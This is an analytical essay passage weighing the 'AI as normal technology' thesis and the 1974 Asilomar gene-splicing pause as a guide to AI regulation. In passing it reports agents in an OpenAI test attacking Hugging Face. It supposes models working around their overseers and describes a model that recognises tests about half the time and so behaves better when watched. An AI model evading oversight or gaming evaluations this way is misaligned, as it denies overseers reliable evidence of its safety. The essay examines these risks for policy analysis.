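Narayanan and Kapoor give this difference much less weight than most people who warn about AI do. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after their 2025 essay, they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They mean that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so governments, firms and users have many chances to shape the result. They do not claim that AI's effects will be small or predictable.

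Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from how technologies are adopted. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganise the work around them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades too. That reason applies well to AI, since a hospital or a law firm also has to change its rules and habits before it can make full use of a new model. They say a sudden breakthrough would not change their minds, because the obstacles are outside the technology. For the same reason, they doubt that AI that improves its own design would lead to superintelligence.

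Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this argument does not cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more awkward for them. It happened during a test, before OpenAI had sold the models involved, so at least one serious harm came from development. They could fairly reply that OpenAI had isolated its agents badly and that ordinary security engineering would have prevented the attack. They think people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals, and that controlling it is not especially hard. They also reject the idea of AI "as an agent in determining its future", a phrase quoted in the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*. If they are right about that, the history of electricity is a good guide. If models increasingly work around their overseers, it will still be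 a good guide to how fast offices adopt AI, but not to whether companies can control it.

### A worked example: from Asilomar to AI

The usual lesson from Asilomar is that scientists who see a danger in their own work can agree to pause, set rules and then continue safely. Fountain, for example, applies this lesson to the AI race.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports a 2015 study in which Grace found several similarities between the biologists and AI researchers, including that both groups worried about relatively novel risks and that the reasoning about those risks was complex. In both cases the people doing the work gave the warning, and few laboratories could do the most worrying experiments. The biologists' containment levels also resemble the safeguard levels in Anthropic's policy.

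The two cases also differ in at least three ways. The biologists worked mostly in universities, they had no products on sale, and their governments were not openly racing over gene splicing. The Soviet Union did start a secret weapons programme in those years that later used the technique, and the pause did nothing to slow it. Both lists have enough entries to proceed under May's rule, but they don't show which similarities and differences matter. To work that out, we need to know why the 1974 pause held.

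| Why the pause held in 1974 | Does the same reason apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Most of the laboratories depended on money from the NIH | No, because AI companies depend on private investors and customers |
| Researchers could use the new method on a less worrying gene | Partly, since companies can do safety research or improve older models |
| Waiting cost a scientist some credit, but no sales | No, because a delayed model costs revenue and perhaps the lead |
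| The organisers had promised a meeting early the next year | Not yet, as the companies have set no common date |

Only one of the four reasons applies even partly to AI, so the 1974 pause is weak evidence that AI companies could keep to a joint voluntary pause for seven months. It is still good evidence that experts can agree on graded precautions before anyone has been hurt.

The years just after Asilomar are a better guide to AI, because by then the scientists had commercial rivals. In the insulin race, Genentech avoided the strictest rules by using synthetic DNA, which was legal and probably safe. An AI company could similarly stay within a limit on computing power by finding better algorithms, but that might not reduce the danger.

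Asilomar provides almost no evidence about whether the fear of AI will prove exaggerated. People also use the case to argue that it will, because the fear of gene splicing in 1974 mostly did, but gene splicing turned out to pose little danger for reasons that have no counterpart in AI, such as how poorly weakened bacteria survive outside the laboratory.

Regulators relaxed the rules on gene splicing after several years of experiments without harm. A similar record is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model that can detect tests, as OpenAI's Astra could about half the time. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations. If it never recognises a test, the chance that it behaves well in all of 20 tests is about 12%. If it recognises half of them and always behaves well in those, the chance rises to about 36%.

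Alexander's question here is what would change this verdict on the 1974 pause. The most important change would be an authority with the kind of power over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists. The law Amodei has requested would let regulators block a model's training. It would go further than the NIH could because it would cover private companies, but it would not cover laboratories in other countries.
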